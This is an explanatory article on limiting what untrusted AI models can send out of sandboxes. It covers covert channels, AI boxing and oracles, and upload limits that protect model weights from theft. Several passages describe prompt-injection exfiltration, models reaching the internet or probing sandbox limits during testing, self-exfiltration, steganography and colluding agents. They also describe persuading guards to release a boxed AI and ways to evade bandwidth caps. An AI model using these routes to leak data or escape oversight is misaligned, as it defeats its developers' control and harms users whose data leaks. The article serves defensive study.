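# Restricting what untrusted AI can send out of its sandbox

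## What it means to restrict what leaves a sandbox

A sandbox is a computing environment isolated from the machine and networks around it, so that mistakes or malicious code in a program running inside do little damage elsewhere. Sandboxes are much older than today's AI. *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of Java applets, small programs that web pages once ran in visitors' browsers, usually without access to the visitors' files or network. AI developers now use sandboxes for models and for the code that models write and run.

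Egress is anything that leaves the sandbox: an answer to a user, a file, a network request, or even a signal that nobody meant as a message. An egress restriction is a rule or device that limits where output may go, how much of it may leave, or what it may contain. Developers use these restrictions to contain an untrusted model, which is one they do not assume will behave well when they design its safeguards. The model may turn out to be harmless, but the safeguards have to work even if it is not.

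Restricting egress (what leaves the sandbox) is a separate job from isolating the machine. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), written for the hosting company Vercel, illustrates this with an agent, a model that carries out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line. The agent reads a code repository in which someone has planted an instruction to upload private data, and it writes a program to do so. If the network is open, the program sends the files without breaking out of its virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system), which works as designed.

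Blocking all egress would solve the problem but make the sandbox useless, because nobody would ever see the answer. An agent may have to copy a repository, install a software package, query a database or upload its result. Tuttle proposes allowing only the connections a task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. The sandbox would allow access to the package registry during setup, block it before the generated code runs, briefly allow one destination for the output, and then block all connections.

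### Why reading from the web also sends data

A model that is allowed to read from the internet but not write to it can still send information out. To fetch a page, software sends the server a request containing the page's address, which can hold much more text than the name of a site. The people who run the server receive all of that text, and they commonly log every address requested.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how attackers exploit a model's web access to steal private data. They put text on a page that tricks the model into loading an address containing something private, such as the user's email address or the title of a document. The address may be loaded as an embedded image, so the user notices nothing, and the model doesn't have to mention the private data in the conversation. A model with read-only access to the whole web can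 therefore send data to anyone who owns a web server.

OpenAI's defence lets an agent load a page automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that page's exact address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations. For any other address, the agent tries a different site or the user sees a warning. Checking requests against a list of reputable sites would have been simpler, but it can miss where a request ends up, because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere.

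### Weights, secrets, actions and messages

The defender should try to stop at least four different things, and a restriction that works well against one may do nothing about another.

Engineers have done the most work on preventing the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's protections. In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt contrasts the large size of weights with that of the things defenders usually guard, such as source code or dissidents' emails, which are small enough to be sent out quickly. (Exfiltration means moving data out of a protected environment without permission.) A leading model's weights take up roughly a terabyte, or a trillion bytes, though some estimates are several times that.

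The defender has no such advantage against leaks of small secrets. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack in which text in a code repository led a coding assistant to send out private SSH keys, which let their holder log in to other computers. A key of this kind, a password or a diagnosis fits in a few lines of text.

An AI can do harm without leaking any information if it can send commands out of its sandbox, for example to delete a database's records or attack a stranger's server. In August 2026 OpenAI tightened its research sandboxes after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic searched its records for similar cases and found four models that had reached the open internet, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned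 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported the following month.

Messages to other AI agents are the hardest of the four to measure. The danger is in what the receiver does next. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) argues that two capable agents with enough shared background can each work out, without communicating, which fact about a confidential record would do the most damage. One agent then only has to send the other the value of that fact, which in the extreme case is a single yes or no.

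### Who does the sending

In much of the work on weight theft, the sender is a human attacker and the model is only what gets stolen. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who has taken over an inference server, the machine that runs a model for customers, and hides pieces of the weights in the ordinary replies it sends.

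The model itself can also be the sender. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists "self-exfiltration and autonomous operation" among the risks that Anthropic weighed for its model Claude Opus 4.6. A model may try to get around its sandbox just to finish a task, without wanting to escape. OpenAI reported that its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into the limits of their environment, whereas a newer one often kept working on its task and sometimes looked for ways to act outside its sandbox.

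Some defences work against only one of these senders. Rinberg and colleagues compare each reply with what the model should have produced and flag differences, which can expose an attacker who tampers with replies. They note that this offers no defence if revealing the weights is the model's intended behaviour, because the reply then matches what was expected. A cap on the amount of data that can leave is cruder but covers both senders. Greenblatt proposes it against both misuse and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The strongest version would hold even if an attacker completely controlled the inference servers, provided the device that enforces the cap was outside the attacker's control.

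Prompt injection, the planting of instructions in material that a model will read, is hard to classify because an outsider writes the instructions but the model sends the traffic. For containment, it seems best to count the model as the sender, since the traffic comes from inside the sandbox with whatever permissions the model has.

### Four kinds of restriction

Network isolation removes routes out of the sandbox. Complete isolation leaves no outside connections, but operators more often use default deny, which blocks every destination except those on an approved list, called an allowlist. A computer in an exam room that opens only the exam's website works this way. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a reference design for securing AI agents, lets an agent reach the service that looks up network names, an internal gateway and a short allowlist, typically just the address of the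 model it runs on. The sandboxes that run the agent's code usually can't send traffic to external networks. If a task needs the internet, the traffic requires approval and goes through a proxy that inspects it.

It is hard to know what counts as a route out of a sandbox. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) observes that a sandbox no longer gives complete protection once a component can communicate through one unfiltered channel. The name-lookup service and the package server are also exits, but they are easy to forget because they look like background infrastructure.

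A volume limit caps how much data may leave, whatever the destination. For example, some mail servers refuse attachments above a certain size. The best-known case in AI is Anthropic's "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the systems that hold its model weights. *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes these controls as part of the stricter security the company adopted with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Because the weights are so large, copying them out would cause unusually heavy outbound traffic, which security systems can detect and block before the copy is complete.

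Content filters check what an output contains. A simple example is an office mail system that holds back any message containing a credit card number. Anthropic's classifiers, programs trained to recognise a narrow class of information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, similarly check a model's replies in real time. Anthropic acknowledges that they may occasionally block legitimate requests. The share of harmless outputs that a filter wrongly flags is its false-positive rate. Even a low rate can affect many replies when a service handles millions of them.

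Under trusted monitoring, a program, a weaker model or a person inspects the output and can block or report it. ChatGPT users may have acted as monitors themselves. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a safeguard for when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. The safeguard either blocks the transmission or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. Monitoring overlaps with content filtering, since a classifier is also a kind of model. Roughly, the difference is that monitoring can check whether a particular output makes sense given the task, instead of applying the same test to every output.

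Two kinds of hidden communication are a problem for all of these. Steganography hides a message inside output that looks ordinary, which "hides the existence of the communication", according to NIST's *steganography* entry. The output goes to a permitted destination and reads like any other, so a filter that looks for suspicious strings finds none. A covert channel passes information through something that was never meant for communication, such as the timing of events. A cap on the number of bytes doesn't limit what the pauses between them can convey. Access rules miss covert channels because the two parties break the security policy without exceeding their access rights, according to NIST's *covert channel* entry. The computer scientist Butler Lampson raised the problem in 1973 with the example of a program that could encode a customer's secrets in the exact amount of the customer's bill.

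### Bits, rates and capacity

The amount of information that a restriction still lets out can be measured in bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the 1948 paper that founded information theory, Shannon measures information by the number of possibilities a sender chooses from. A switch with two positions holds one bit. Ten such switches have 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, combined settings and hold ten bits. In general, a choice among M equally likely possibilities carries log<sub>2</sub> M bits.

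Shannon's example of a rate is the teletype, a machine that sends typed text over a wire. Because it has 32 symbols, each symbol carries five bits, so a machine that sends n symbols a second has a capacity of 5n bits per second. Capacity is the maximum rate, and the actual traffic may carry much less. On a noisy line, capacity is the highest rate at which information gets through reliably.

A defender can apply this measure without guessing how the sender encodes its message, by counting the outputs that a receiver could tell apart. If a sandbox can return only "yes" or "no", and nothing else about the reply varies, each reply carries at most one bit, however clever the model is. OpenAI's rule about web addresses stops a model from composing an address but still lets it choose one, and a free choice among 1,024 known pages carries up to ten bits.

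The counting also shows that a volume limit protects some secrets better than others. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026), by Roy Rinberg and co-authors, describes a single wire that lets 100 gigabytes a day, or about 9.3 million bits per second, out of the machine holding the model. The table compares this wire with one a thousand times slower.

| What leaves | Size in bits | At 100 gigabytes a day | At 100 megabytes a day |
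|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a one-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 10 days | 27 years |
| A model's answer to a competition mathematics problem | about 18,000 | 0.002 seconds | 2 seconds |
| A short private key | 256 | 0.00003 seconds | 0.03 seconds |
| A yes or no | 1 | under a millionth of a second | 0.0001 seconds |

Slowing the connection a thousandfold means that stealing the weights takes decades instead of days, but the key still gets out in less time than it takes to blink. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much harm they do. Shannon deliberately set meaning aside as "irrelevant to the engineering problem", which it was for a telephone company. Schroeder de Witt accepts the classical limits on leaked information but denies that they limit the damage, at least when the sender can choose the most harmful bit to send.

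### What is bounded, on what assumptions, at what cost

To assess a claim that a restriction works, we need to know what it bounds, what has to be true for the bound to hold, and how much useful work it prevents. Hempel and colleagues state all three openly for their monitor, KAIROS, which makes it a convenient example. KAIROS sits at the edge of a virtual machine and can release an agent's file changes and network requests, refuse them, or hold them until it has more evidence. It bounds the agent's effects, because nothing takes effect outside until the monitor releases it, and a refused request never becomes visible there.

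That guarantee assumes that the agent has no other channel to the outside, that the host computer and the monitor are sound, and that the company supplying the model does not collude with the attacker. Hempel and colleagues also exclude covert channels and any harm that the text of the agent's reply might do. These exclusions are reasonable for a tool meant to stop prompt injection, but they mean the guarantee does not cover a model that hides messages in its answers.

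On AgentDojo, a standard test of agents under prompt injection, the full version of KAIROS completed 85.1% of harmless tasks, about the same as the 82.7% completed by an agent with no defence, and cut the success rate of attacks from 47.0% to 2.7%. This version uses a language model to judge doubtful cases. A strict version, which refuses everything the operator's written policy does not allow, completed only 42.7% of harmless tasks, and any improvement in stopping attacks was within the variation between runs.

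An operator cannot set a volume limit below the amount of data that customers need to receive. Friction can also weaken the protection. One reason OpenAI gives for avoiding rigid lists of approved sites is that frequent false alarms can train people to click through warnings without thinking.

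## The confinement problem of 1973 and the first boxed-AI proposals

In the early 1970s many people shared one large computer, and a user might run a program that somebody else had written and wanted to keep secret. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) looked for ways to stop such a program from passing on the data it worked with. He called the user's own program the customer, the borrowed program the service, and the person who supplied it the owner. For example, a tax calculator needs the customer's income to work out the tax, but its owner doesn't need to know that income.

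The service can hurt the customer by giving wrong results or by leaking the customer's data to the service's owner. Wrong results give the customer evidence for a complaint, but a leak usually leaves no sign. Lampson saw no general technical remedy for wrong results short of certifying the program, so he dealt only with leaks. He defined a confined program as one that may fail to do its job but cannot pass information to any program except its caller.

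### How a bill can carry a secret

Some of the leaks he listed are crude. The service can write the data into one of the owner's files, send a message to the owner's program, or remember the data until the owner next runs it. Others use things not normally thought of as messages. While one program has a file open, the system may stop other programs from opening it, so the file's availability can serve as a one-bit signal. The service can also vary its use of the processor and disk, which another program can detect from changes in the machine's speed. Other users' activity blurs this signal, but a suitable code will still get the information through, though more slowly, as long as the effect is not zero.

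The bill is harder to deal with because the owner has to receive a copy. Suppose a plausible bill could be any whole number of cents within a range of about ten dollars. That gives 1,024 possible amounts, enough to carry ten bits. If the customer insists on whole dollars, about ten amounts remain and the bill can carry a little over three bits. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

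Lampson sorted the leaks into three classes. Storage channels are places where the service can write and an unconfined program can read, such as files and file locks. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, have a proper use, but the service can also hide extra information in them. He used the term "covert channels" only for things that were not designed to carry information, such as the load on the machine. Security engineers later widened the term to include storage channels.

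### Lampson's rules for confinement

A confined program must not keep information from one call to the next. Total isolation, in which the program also never calls any other program, would then be enough to confine it. Lampson thought total isolation impractical because even reading from a disk involves the operating system. He therefore let a confined program call other programs if each was either trusted or also confined. Nothing can confine the operating system itself, so the customer has to trust it.

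The bill and the load on the machine need a different rule, which Lampson called masking. The customer, rather than the service, determines what goes into the channel. For the bill, this works like a purchase order. The service's owner publishes the rates, the customer calculates the price from them, and the service can refuse the job. For the load, the operating system has to make the service's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses.

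Those delays and disk accesses can be expensive, so Lampson suggested that a customer who can accept some leakage could pay less by limiting a channel's capacity instead of closing it. His 1973 note describes blocking a known covert channel as "conceptually straightforward", although later accounts sometimes give a different reason for his suggestion. Schroeder de Witt, for example, writes that Lampson recommended smaller channels where a channel cannot be removed. Finding the channels was harder than blocking them. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could identify all of them in a system of even moderate complexity, and a customer can't limit a channel that nobody has noticed.

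### The Orange Book's limits in bits per second

The US Defense Department quantified acceptable leakage in its Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria, known as the Orange Book. The criteria first appeared in 1983 and became a departmental standard in December 1985. They graded computers that handled classified or sensitive data. One section, *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, gives three leakage rates.

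A channel's bandwidth counts as "high" above 100 bits per second. Many computer terminals ran at about that speed, and it seemed wrong to call a computer secure if it could leak secrets as fast as a common terminal ran. Channels below 1 bit per second are acceptable in most settings, because slow channels were built so deeply into these systems that removing them could cost a great deal. Wherever possible, the system should be able to record the use of channels that may exceed one bit in ten seconds, so that administrators can detect a serious leak.

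Developers seeking grade B2 or higher had to search for storage channels and estimate the maximum rate of each. Grade B3 added timing channels, in which a program signals by changing how quickly the system responds, and the top grade, A1, required formal mathematical methods.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) advised developers on how to meet these requirements. One example compares two channels in Secure Xenix, a security-hardened version of Unix, on an IBM desktop computer. The first relied on filling up a table of files and could carry about 48 bits per second, so a developer would have to slow it almost fiftyfold to meet the limit of 1 bit per second. The other relied on whether a directory was empty and already met the limit, at about half a bit per second.

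Most systems numbered programs in the order they started, and two programs could use those numbers as a channel to communicate at 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random made the rate negligible and hardly affected performance. Another way to slow channels was to blur the clock that programs could read, which reduced the performance of a VAX, a common minicomputer of the time, by 5–6%. Engineers could also add dummy programs that interfered with a channel. These removed up to about 75% of a typical channel's capacity but tended to slow down everyone else's work too.

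Recording a channel's use offers limited protection. A sender can encrypt data before leaking it, so an auditor who finds a channel in use generally can't tell what was sent, or even whether it was real data or noise. The sender can also make the activity look like ordinary use of the system.

Gligor found no specific policy that justified the limits of 0.1 and 1 bit per second, and he argued that the right limit depends on what the computer holds. He imagined a system that processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops and has a channel of 10,000 bits per second, a hundred times the "high" threshold. He considered the threat negligible. Each image would take about 200 seconds to leak, so an hour of leaking would yield at most 18 images, less than 0.2% of the collection, and an auditor would probably notice the channel being used for that long.

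Gligor's other system generates 64-bit encryption keys that stay valid for an eight-hour session. A channel of only 0.1 bits per second can leak a key in under 11 minutes, and the thief can then use it for the rest of the session. Gligor proposed a limit of 0.002 bits per second for this system. At that rate, a key takes more than eight hours to leak, so it expires first.

### A key and a model's weights at one bit per second

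The same arithmetic applies to an AI developer's secrets. At 1 bit per second, a 256-bit key would take 256 seconds to send, a little over four minutes. A terabyte of model weights is 8 trillion bits, which would take roughly 250,000 years.

| Rate | Status in the Orange Book | 256-bit key | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits per second | Above this, the system should be able to record use | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
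| 1 bit per second | Below this, acceptable in most settings | 4 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 bits per second | Above this, "high" | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |

Even at the rate the Defense Department considered "high" for a channel, a thief would need 2,500 years to copy the weights. Someone who only wants to protect weights can therefore tolerate much faster channels than the department could. Modern upload limits allow millions of bits per second.

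Even a slow channel can leak a small secret if it stays open long enough. A channel of 1 bit per second carries about 32 million bits in a year, or nearly four megabytes, which is enough for the text of several novels. Limiting the rate protects a key only if the key expires, or the operator shuts down the sandbox, before enough bits have leaked. A patient's diagnosis doesn't expire, so slowing the channel only delays the leak.

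### One-way links

An operator who can't accept any leakage over a network can use a data diode, a link whose hardware carries data in only one direction. A common design is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a light detector at the other. The detector can't emit light, so even an attacker who controls the computers at both ends can't send anything back along the fibre.

Military computer systems already had a rule of this kind in software. Gligor describes a policy that lets a program send messages only to programs at the same or a higher security level. Reports from an unclassified network can flow into a secret one, but nothing may flow back. Software that enforces the rule can contain mistakes, and the two programs may be able to signal each other through a shared disk or processor. A diode between two separate machines removes both problems, at least for the wire that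 connects them.

With a data diode, the receiver can't reply. Most network software relies on the receiver to confirm that data has arrived and to request anything missing. Without those replies, the sender can't detect losses, so it has to send extra copies or error-correcting data, which may not be enough. Web browsing, remote login and database queries don't work at all, because each needs a request in one direction and an answer in the other. Some devices let confirmations back through at randomised times, which makes the connection more reliable but reopens a slow covert channel.

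The diode's direction determines how it restricts an untrusted model. If it points into the sandbox, the model can receive documents and software updates, but nothing it produces can leave by that route. Staff could still read the answers on a screen inside the secure room and leave with the information, at least in memory. If the diode points out of the sandbox, answers can leave and outsiders can't send the model instructions over the link, but the diode doesn't limit what the answers contain.

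### Questions that allow only one bit

In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler suggested that people might confine superhuman machines and still study and use their output. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" version of the singularity, a runaway growth of machine intelligence. Developers would keep the first such systems in a simulated world until they understood how the systems behaved. Chalmers recognised that a perfectly leakproof world would be pointless, because people must at least be able to observe it.

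Yampolskiy (2011), in *Leakproofing the singularity*, treated boxing an AI as a confinement problem and proposed a protocol for communicating with the AI. People would ask only "safe questions", which a human could eventually answer without the AI's help. In his example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer that seem equally likely to work, and each would take three years to develop and test. The scientist asks the AI which to try first. If exactly one works, choosing at random finds it in four and a half years on average, and perfect advice reduces that to three.

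The answer fits in one bit, which leaves very little room for a hidden message. The choice of question limits the harm, because the scientist might have tried either cure anyway. At worst she loses three years, as she would with an unlucky guess. Counting bits would not limit the harm by itself, as Schroeder de Witt later argued about colluding agents. Yampolskiy also wanted a group of experts to review the questions, and he wanted all contact with the AI to go through simple programs that had no power to release it. He believed the protocol would prevent leaks even if the AI had a full description of it.

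Having the customer write down every permitted answer, and letting the AI only choose among them, is about as close as a useful AI can get to Lampson's masking rule. The customer can't calculate the answer in advance, as they could a bill, or they would have no reason to ask.

The protection weakens with each question. Twenty yes-or-no answers can pick out one of 1,048,576 sequences, and an AI with aims of its own might steer a research programme through a series of choices that each look harmless. Wrong advice would also be hard to recognise. Lampson's customer could point to incorrect results, but a scientist who tries the wrong cure first would probably blame bad luck.

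It is also unclear how many important questions would qualify. Experts must already have narrowed the problem to a few options and be content to choose among them at random, and much of the difficulty of research is in getting that far. James Babcock's slides on AI containment describe allowing only a few multiple-choice questions as the strictest possible policy and list it among the expensive strategies. If the advice proved good, the people asking would be tempted to allow longer answers.

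Yampolskiy thought long-term, secure confinement was unlikely to be possible and hoped the protocol would give researchers a little more time to find a permanent solution. In the paper's abstract, he claimed only that it "might delay" harm.

### Oracles and the people who read their answers

*Thinking inside the box* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, considers an oracle AI, which only answers questions. It would be much more useful than a system limited to yes or no, because its operators could ask it to explain something or propose a plan. One precaution is to reset the oracle after each answer, so that it can't build up knowledge of the people it deals with or pursue a plan across many conversations. Lampson had likewise required that a confined program remember nothing between calls.

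Counting bits loses most of its protective value when the oracle gives written answers. Five hundred words of English take up about 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits at eight bits per character. Even if the oracle could vary only a tenth of those bits without making the text look odd, the answer would have room for nine 256-bit keys. Resetting the oracle wouldn't help if it could hide a note to its later self in an answer that somebody showed it after the reset.

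Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They worried, among other things, that it could persuade the people who read its answers. Even without a network connection, it could talk someone into giving it one, or into carrying out a plan whose purpose that person didn't understand.

The 1973 rules protect the customer's data from the service's owner but let the service tell the customer anything. They therefore don't help with an oracle, where the customer is the person at risk. Even if the operators closed every covert channel, they would still have to read the answer, and a persuasive answer could sway them without containing a hidden message.

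The early evidence on persuasion came from informal role-play. Some people couldn't imagine that any AI would change their minds, so the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and tried to talk a human guard into releasing it. LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* records five of his trials, in which the guard had to listen for at least two hours, and 26 by Justin Corwin, which had no time limit. The guards gave in during many of the trials, but not all.

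These trials can't support an estimate of how often a real guard would give in. Yudkowsky's guards had approached him, whereas Corwin approached his guards himself. Even in Yudkowsky's last three trials, which he played for stakes of thousands of dollars, the guards were not deciding whether to release a real AI. Yampolskiy called Yudkowsky's protocol unscientific and thought its design favoured the conclusion that confinement is impossible. Still, the trials give reason to doubt the confidence that prompted them, because some guards who expected to refuse let the AI out, even though a human was playing it.

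An operator can reduce the risk by controlling who sees an answer and how freely the AI can shape it. Babcock considered publishing an AI's output much riskier than showing it to developers. He also thought output was safer if the AI had less direct control over it or had produced it for a known objective other than persuasion. By these standards, a program written to pass a fixed set of tests would be safer to read than an essay on whether to trust the AI.

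Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) later proposed guidelines for sandbox software that would let researchers study AI systems of any intelligence level. They wanted the software to guard against leaks and cyberattacks from inside, and against social engineering, the manipulation of people. They saw containment as a tool for testing an AI and did not expect a sandbox to hold a superintelligent one indefinitely.

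## Upload limits that keep model weights from being stolen

The proposals for boxing an AI had to deal with harmful messages that might be only a few words long. Model weights are easier to contain because a thief has to get most of an enormous file out. A terabyte of weights is about as large as 330 million 500-word answers, so a connection can be fast enough to deliver a great many answers but too slow to copy the model in a useful amount of time.

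The advantage shrinks as more people use the model, because their combined output can approach the size of the weights even though each customer's share is negligible. Greenblatt cites a figure of about 100 billion generated words a day from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. At six bytes a word, including the space, that is 600 gigabytes a day, or more than half the size of a one-terabyte model.

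### The theft-time formula

Under an upload limit, the time a thief needs is

T = S / (f × B)

where S is the size of the weights, B is the amount of data the limit lets out per day, and f is the share of B that the thief can use without anyone noticing. T comes out in days.

If the weights are 1 terabyte and the limit is 1 terabyte a day, a thief who used the whole limit (f = 1) would need 1 / (1 × 1) = 1 day. But customers would get no answers that day, and the company would soon discover the cause. To stay hidden, the thief has to leave most of the capacity for real traffic. If the thief uses only 1% of the limit (f = 0.01), the theft takes 1 / (0.01 × 1) = 100 days.

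Greenblatt expected f to be small. Even a thief who controlled the servers would find it hard to fake a large volume of customer traffic for months. The thief could instead hide data in real answers, but this tends to make them odd or worse, and customers might notice. These are reasons rather than measurements, and they apply best to a hacker who tampers with a model's answers. A capable model writing the answers itself might be able to hide more without spoiling them, so a cautious defender would assume a larger f in that case. Checking answers against what the model should have produced can reduce f further.

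A long T can protect the weights even if nobody notices the theft, as long as the model is obsolete by the time the last piece gets out. The slowness of Gligor's channel protected encryption keys in the same way, because the keys expired before they could leak. More often, a long T is useful because it gives the company time to notice the theft. The table shows how likely the thief is to finish if there is a 1% chance each day that somebody notices, with the same weights and limit as before.

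| Share of output the thief can use (f) | Time to steal 1 terabyte | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 day | 99% |
| 10% | 10 days | 90% |
| 1% | 100 days | 37% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 days | under 0.01% |

The first two rows understate the thief's risk, because someone who takes over all of a company's traffic has a much higher than 1% chance of being caught each day. But a limit that stretches the theft from days to months should still make even mediocre monitoring very useful.

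### The 2024 proposals

The policy research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed about thirty experts on securing model weights and set out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. Output limits start at level 3, which is meant to stop criminal hacking groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by state-backed hackers.

At level 3, the limit applies to employees who need to run their own code on the weights. They could use a server that accepts code and data freely but returns results slowly, for example at less than 1% of the size of the weights per year. RAND illustrates this with a limit of 400 kilobytes an hour, at which sending out a terabyte would take about 285 years. (The report converts this to roughly 100 bits per second, but it is closer to 900; the error seems to come from confusing bits with bytes.) Many workflows would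 have to change, since popular software for debugging models and studying their internals gives users the full weights.

RAND also suggested giving each approved researcher a monthly quota of one gigabyte, with perhaps 50 accounts in all. One researcher would need 83 years to send out a terabyte, but all 50 together could do it in 20 months. RAND advised developers to assume that a thief needs at most a tenth of the file, because a less precise copy of the weights might work nearly as well, and part of a model might be dangerous on its own. On that assumption, an attacker who took over all 50 accounts could steal enough of a one-terabyte file in two months, so individual quotas are a poor substitute for a limit on the total.

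Level 4 limits the total data that can leave over all continuous connections between the protected machines and the outside world. Hardware enforces the limit, for instance a cable that can't carry data any faster than the limit allows. An attacker who controls the computers can switch off a limit set in software but can't speed up the cable. RAND gives the example of a yearly limit equal to 5% of the size of the weights, but warns that setting the threshold properly needs more research. At that rate, a thief using the whole connection would still need 20 years to steal a terabyte of weights, or two years if a tenth of them were enough.

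For a one-terabyte model, an upload limit of 5% of its size per year allows about 137 megabytes a day, or some 46,000 answers of 500 words. That could be plenty for a company's own researchers, but a public chatbot that gave ten million such answers a day would reach the daily limit in under seven minutes.

RAND reported a "heated debate" among its experts about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and easy to work with, while others thought them ineffective and severely damaging to legitimate work. The experts may have disagreed partly because they had different workloads in mind.

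Greenblatt had considered the harder case of a public service in February 2024, a few months before RAND's final report. He argued that even there, the total output of a company's best model would probably stay within a few factors of ten of the model's size. Developers following the Chinchilla scaling rule, a guideline for dividing computing power between a model's size and its training data, train on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) for every parameter, or individual weight. A company that expected to generate vastly more tokens than it trained on would probably do better to spend some of its generation budget on training a better model.

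A margin of a few factors of ten is uncomfortably small. If a service sends out 100 times the size of its weights in a year, a thief who can use 1% of the traffic can steal the whole model in that year. Greenblatt therefore looked for ways to reduce the amount of data the service sends out. Rejected drafts and intermediate reasoning can stay in the data centre, and researchers who use the model heavily can work on computers at the same site. He also proposed compressing the answers with the help of a weaker model.

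He imagined a building with thick concrete walls, a single entrance and shielding against radio signals, where guards would search everyone who left. Several independent devices, ideally made by different manufacturing processes, would count the data leaving on a slow outbound cable. This design is attractive partly because counting bytes is much simpler than judging whether traffic is legitimate. A company could build the counter several times from scratch and compare the readings.

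Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that such a limit could cheaply force thieves to breach the data centre's physical security. He gave about a 60% chance that compressing answers and restricting uploads would be a useful defence even without a strong guarantee. He wasn't a security expert, and he based these guesses on 30 to 50 hours of thinking and conversation. He thought the biggest unknown was how much text AI companies' key models would generate, which the companies are in the best position to estimate.

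### What is in force and what is only recommended

Anthropic put bandwidth limits into practice in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, most of them established practice at other companies, but calls the bandwidth limits "a more unique, experimental control". To set the limits, engineers had to find out what data was leaving the company's systems and why, which improved their ability to detect intruders even before the limits were tight enough to prevent theft.

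The stronger protection was still a plan. Anthropic expected the limits to become low enough "over time" that a thief would find it very difficult to copy the weights before being detected. Later still, it might have to move the weights to air-gapped networks, which have no connection to outside networks. The company published no figure for its limit, so outsiders don't know B and can't calculate how long a theft would take.

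This is a more modest aim than Greenblatt's, whose limit was supposed to hold even if nobody noticed the attack. Anthropic's was only supposed to slow the attacker down until somebody did. Anthropic also didn't design these protections to stop governments that target it specifically, or insiders who already have access to systems that process the weights. It was still working to reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its security controls in general. These are especially serious for an upload limit, because a single unlimited route out makes the calculation of T irrelevant.

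The most demanding version so far is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft (version 0.1) dated March 2026. It sets out what a company would need to reach RAND's level 5, which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) wrote it for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. The acknowledgements name security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, but this does not signal their endorsement, and the draft is not binding on any company.

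The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", small isolated zones inside an air-gapped network. Hardware caps the flow of data out of each enclave at a rate low enough to prevent theft "even if attempts go undetected". Thiergart and colleagues assume that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to cross the boundary, and they say that a company has to find other controls if the model is too small for this. They leave the thresholds as an open question.

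That assumption is easier to meet here than in a public chatbot. The main intended user is a company close to automating AI research, whose best models are valuable for the work they do internally. Such a company could do the bulky work inside the enclave and send out only a short experiment plan for less capable models to carry out elsewhere on the network. It could also strip a model's reasoning from its answers before sending them out.

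The cap still has considerable drawbacks. Anything too large to upload has to travel between sites on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues concede that training one model across several distant sites may become infeasible. They speculate that the sites could instead train separately and exchange updates once a day on physical media.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* also aims at level 5, for facilities that run finished models, and adds one-way data diodes. RAND thinks such data centres could be built with proven technology, but their limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access would rule out most ordinary uses. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects.

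### Traffic peaks and many leaking servers

The B in the formula is what the limit allows, which can be much more than customers use. Suppose a service sends out 1 terabyte on a typical day but runs at three times its average rate in the busiest hour. If engineers set a constant limit high enough for that hour, up to 3 terabytes can leave each day. A thief could use the spare 2 terabytes without taking any capacity from customers. Greenblatt's argument that customers would notice bad answers doesn't apply to that traffic, although someone monitoring the volume might notice unusually busy nights.

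The usual fix is to allow short bursts but also cap the total over a longer period. In this example, a daily cap of 1.2 terabytes would leave only about 0.2 terabytes spare, so a thief using only that spare capacity would need five days instead of half a day. But when an unusually busy day hits the cap, the company has to turn customers away or raise the limit. An attacker could generate demand on purpose to get the limit raised.

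Another mistake is to set a limit for each server without considering the total. At a gigabyte a day, one machine would take almost three years to send a terabyte of weights. But if a company runs the model on 10,000 machines and an intruder controls them all, each machine can send a different part of the weights. Together they can send 10 terabytes a day and finish in under two and a half hours.

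The same applies to whole sites. RAND's level 4 allows several protected setups, each with its own copy of the weights. If 20 setups each leaked a different 5% of the weights over a year, the thief would have a full copy by the end of it. Splitting a service among many sites helps against an intruder who gets into only one of them. With ten equal sites and a total limit of 1 terabyte a day, that intruder can send out only a tenth of a terabyte a day, so the theft takes ten times as long.

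### When the model is small or its output is large

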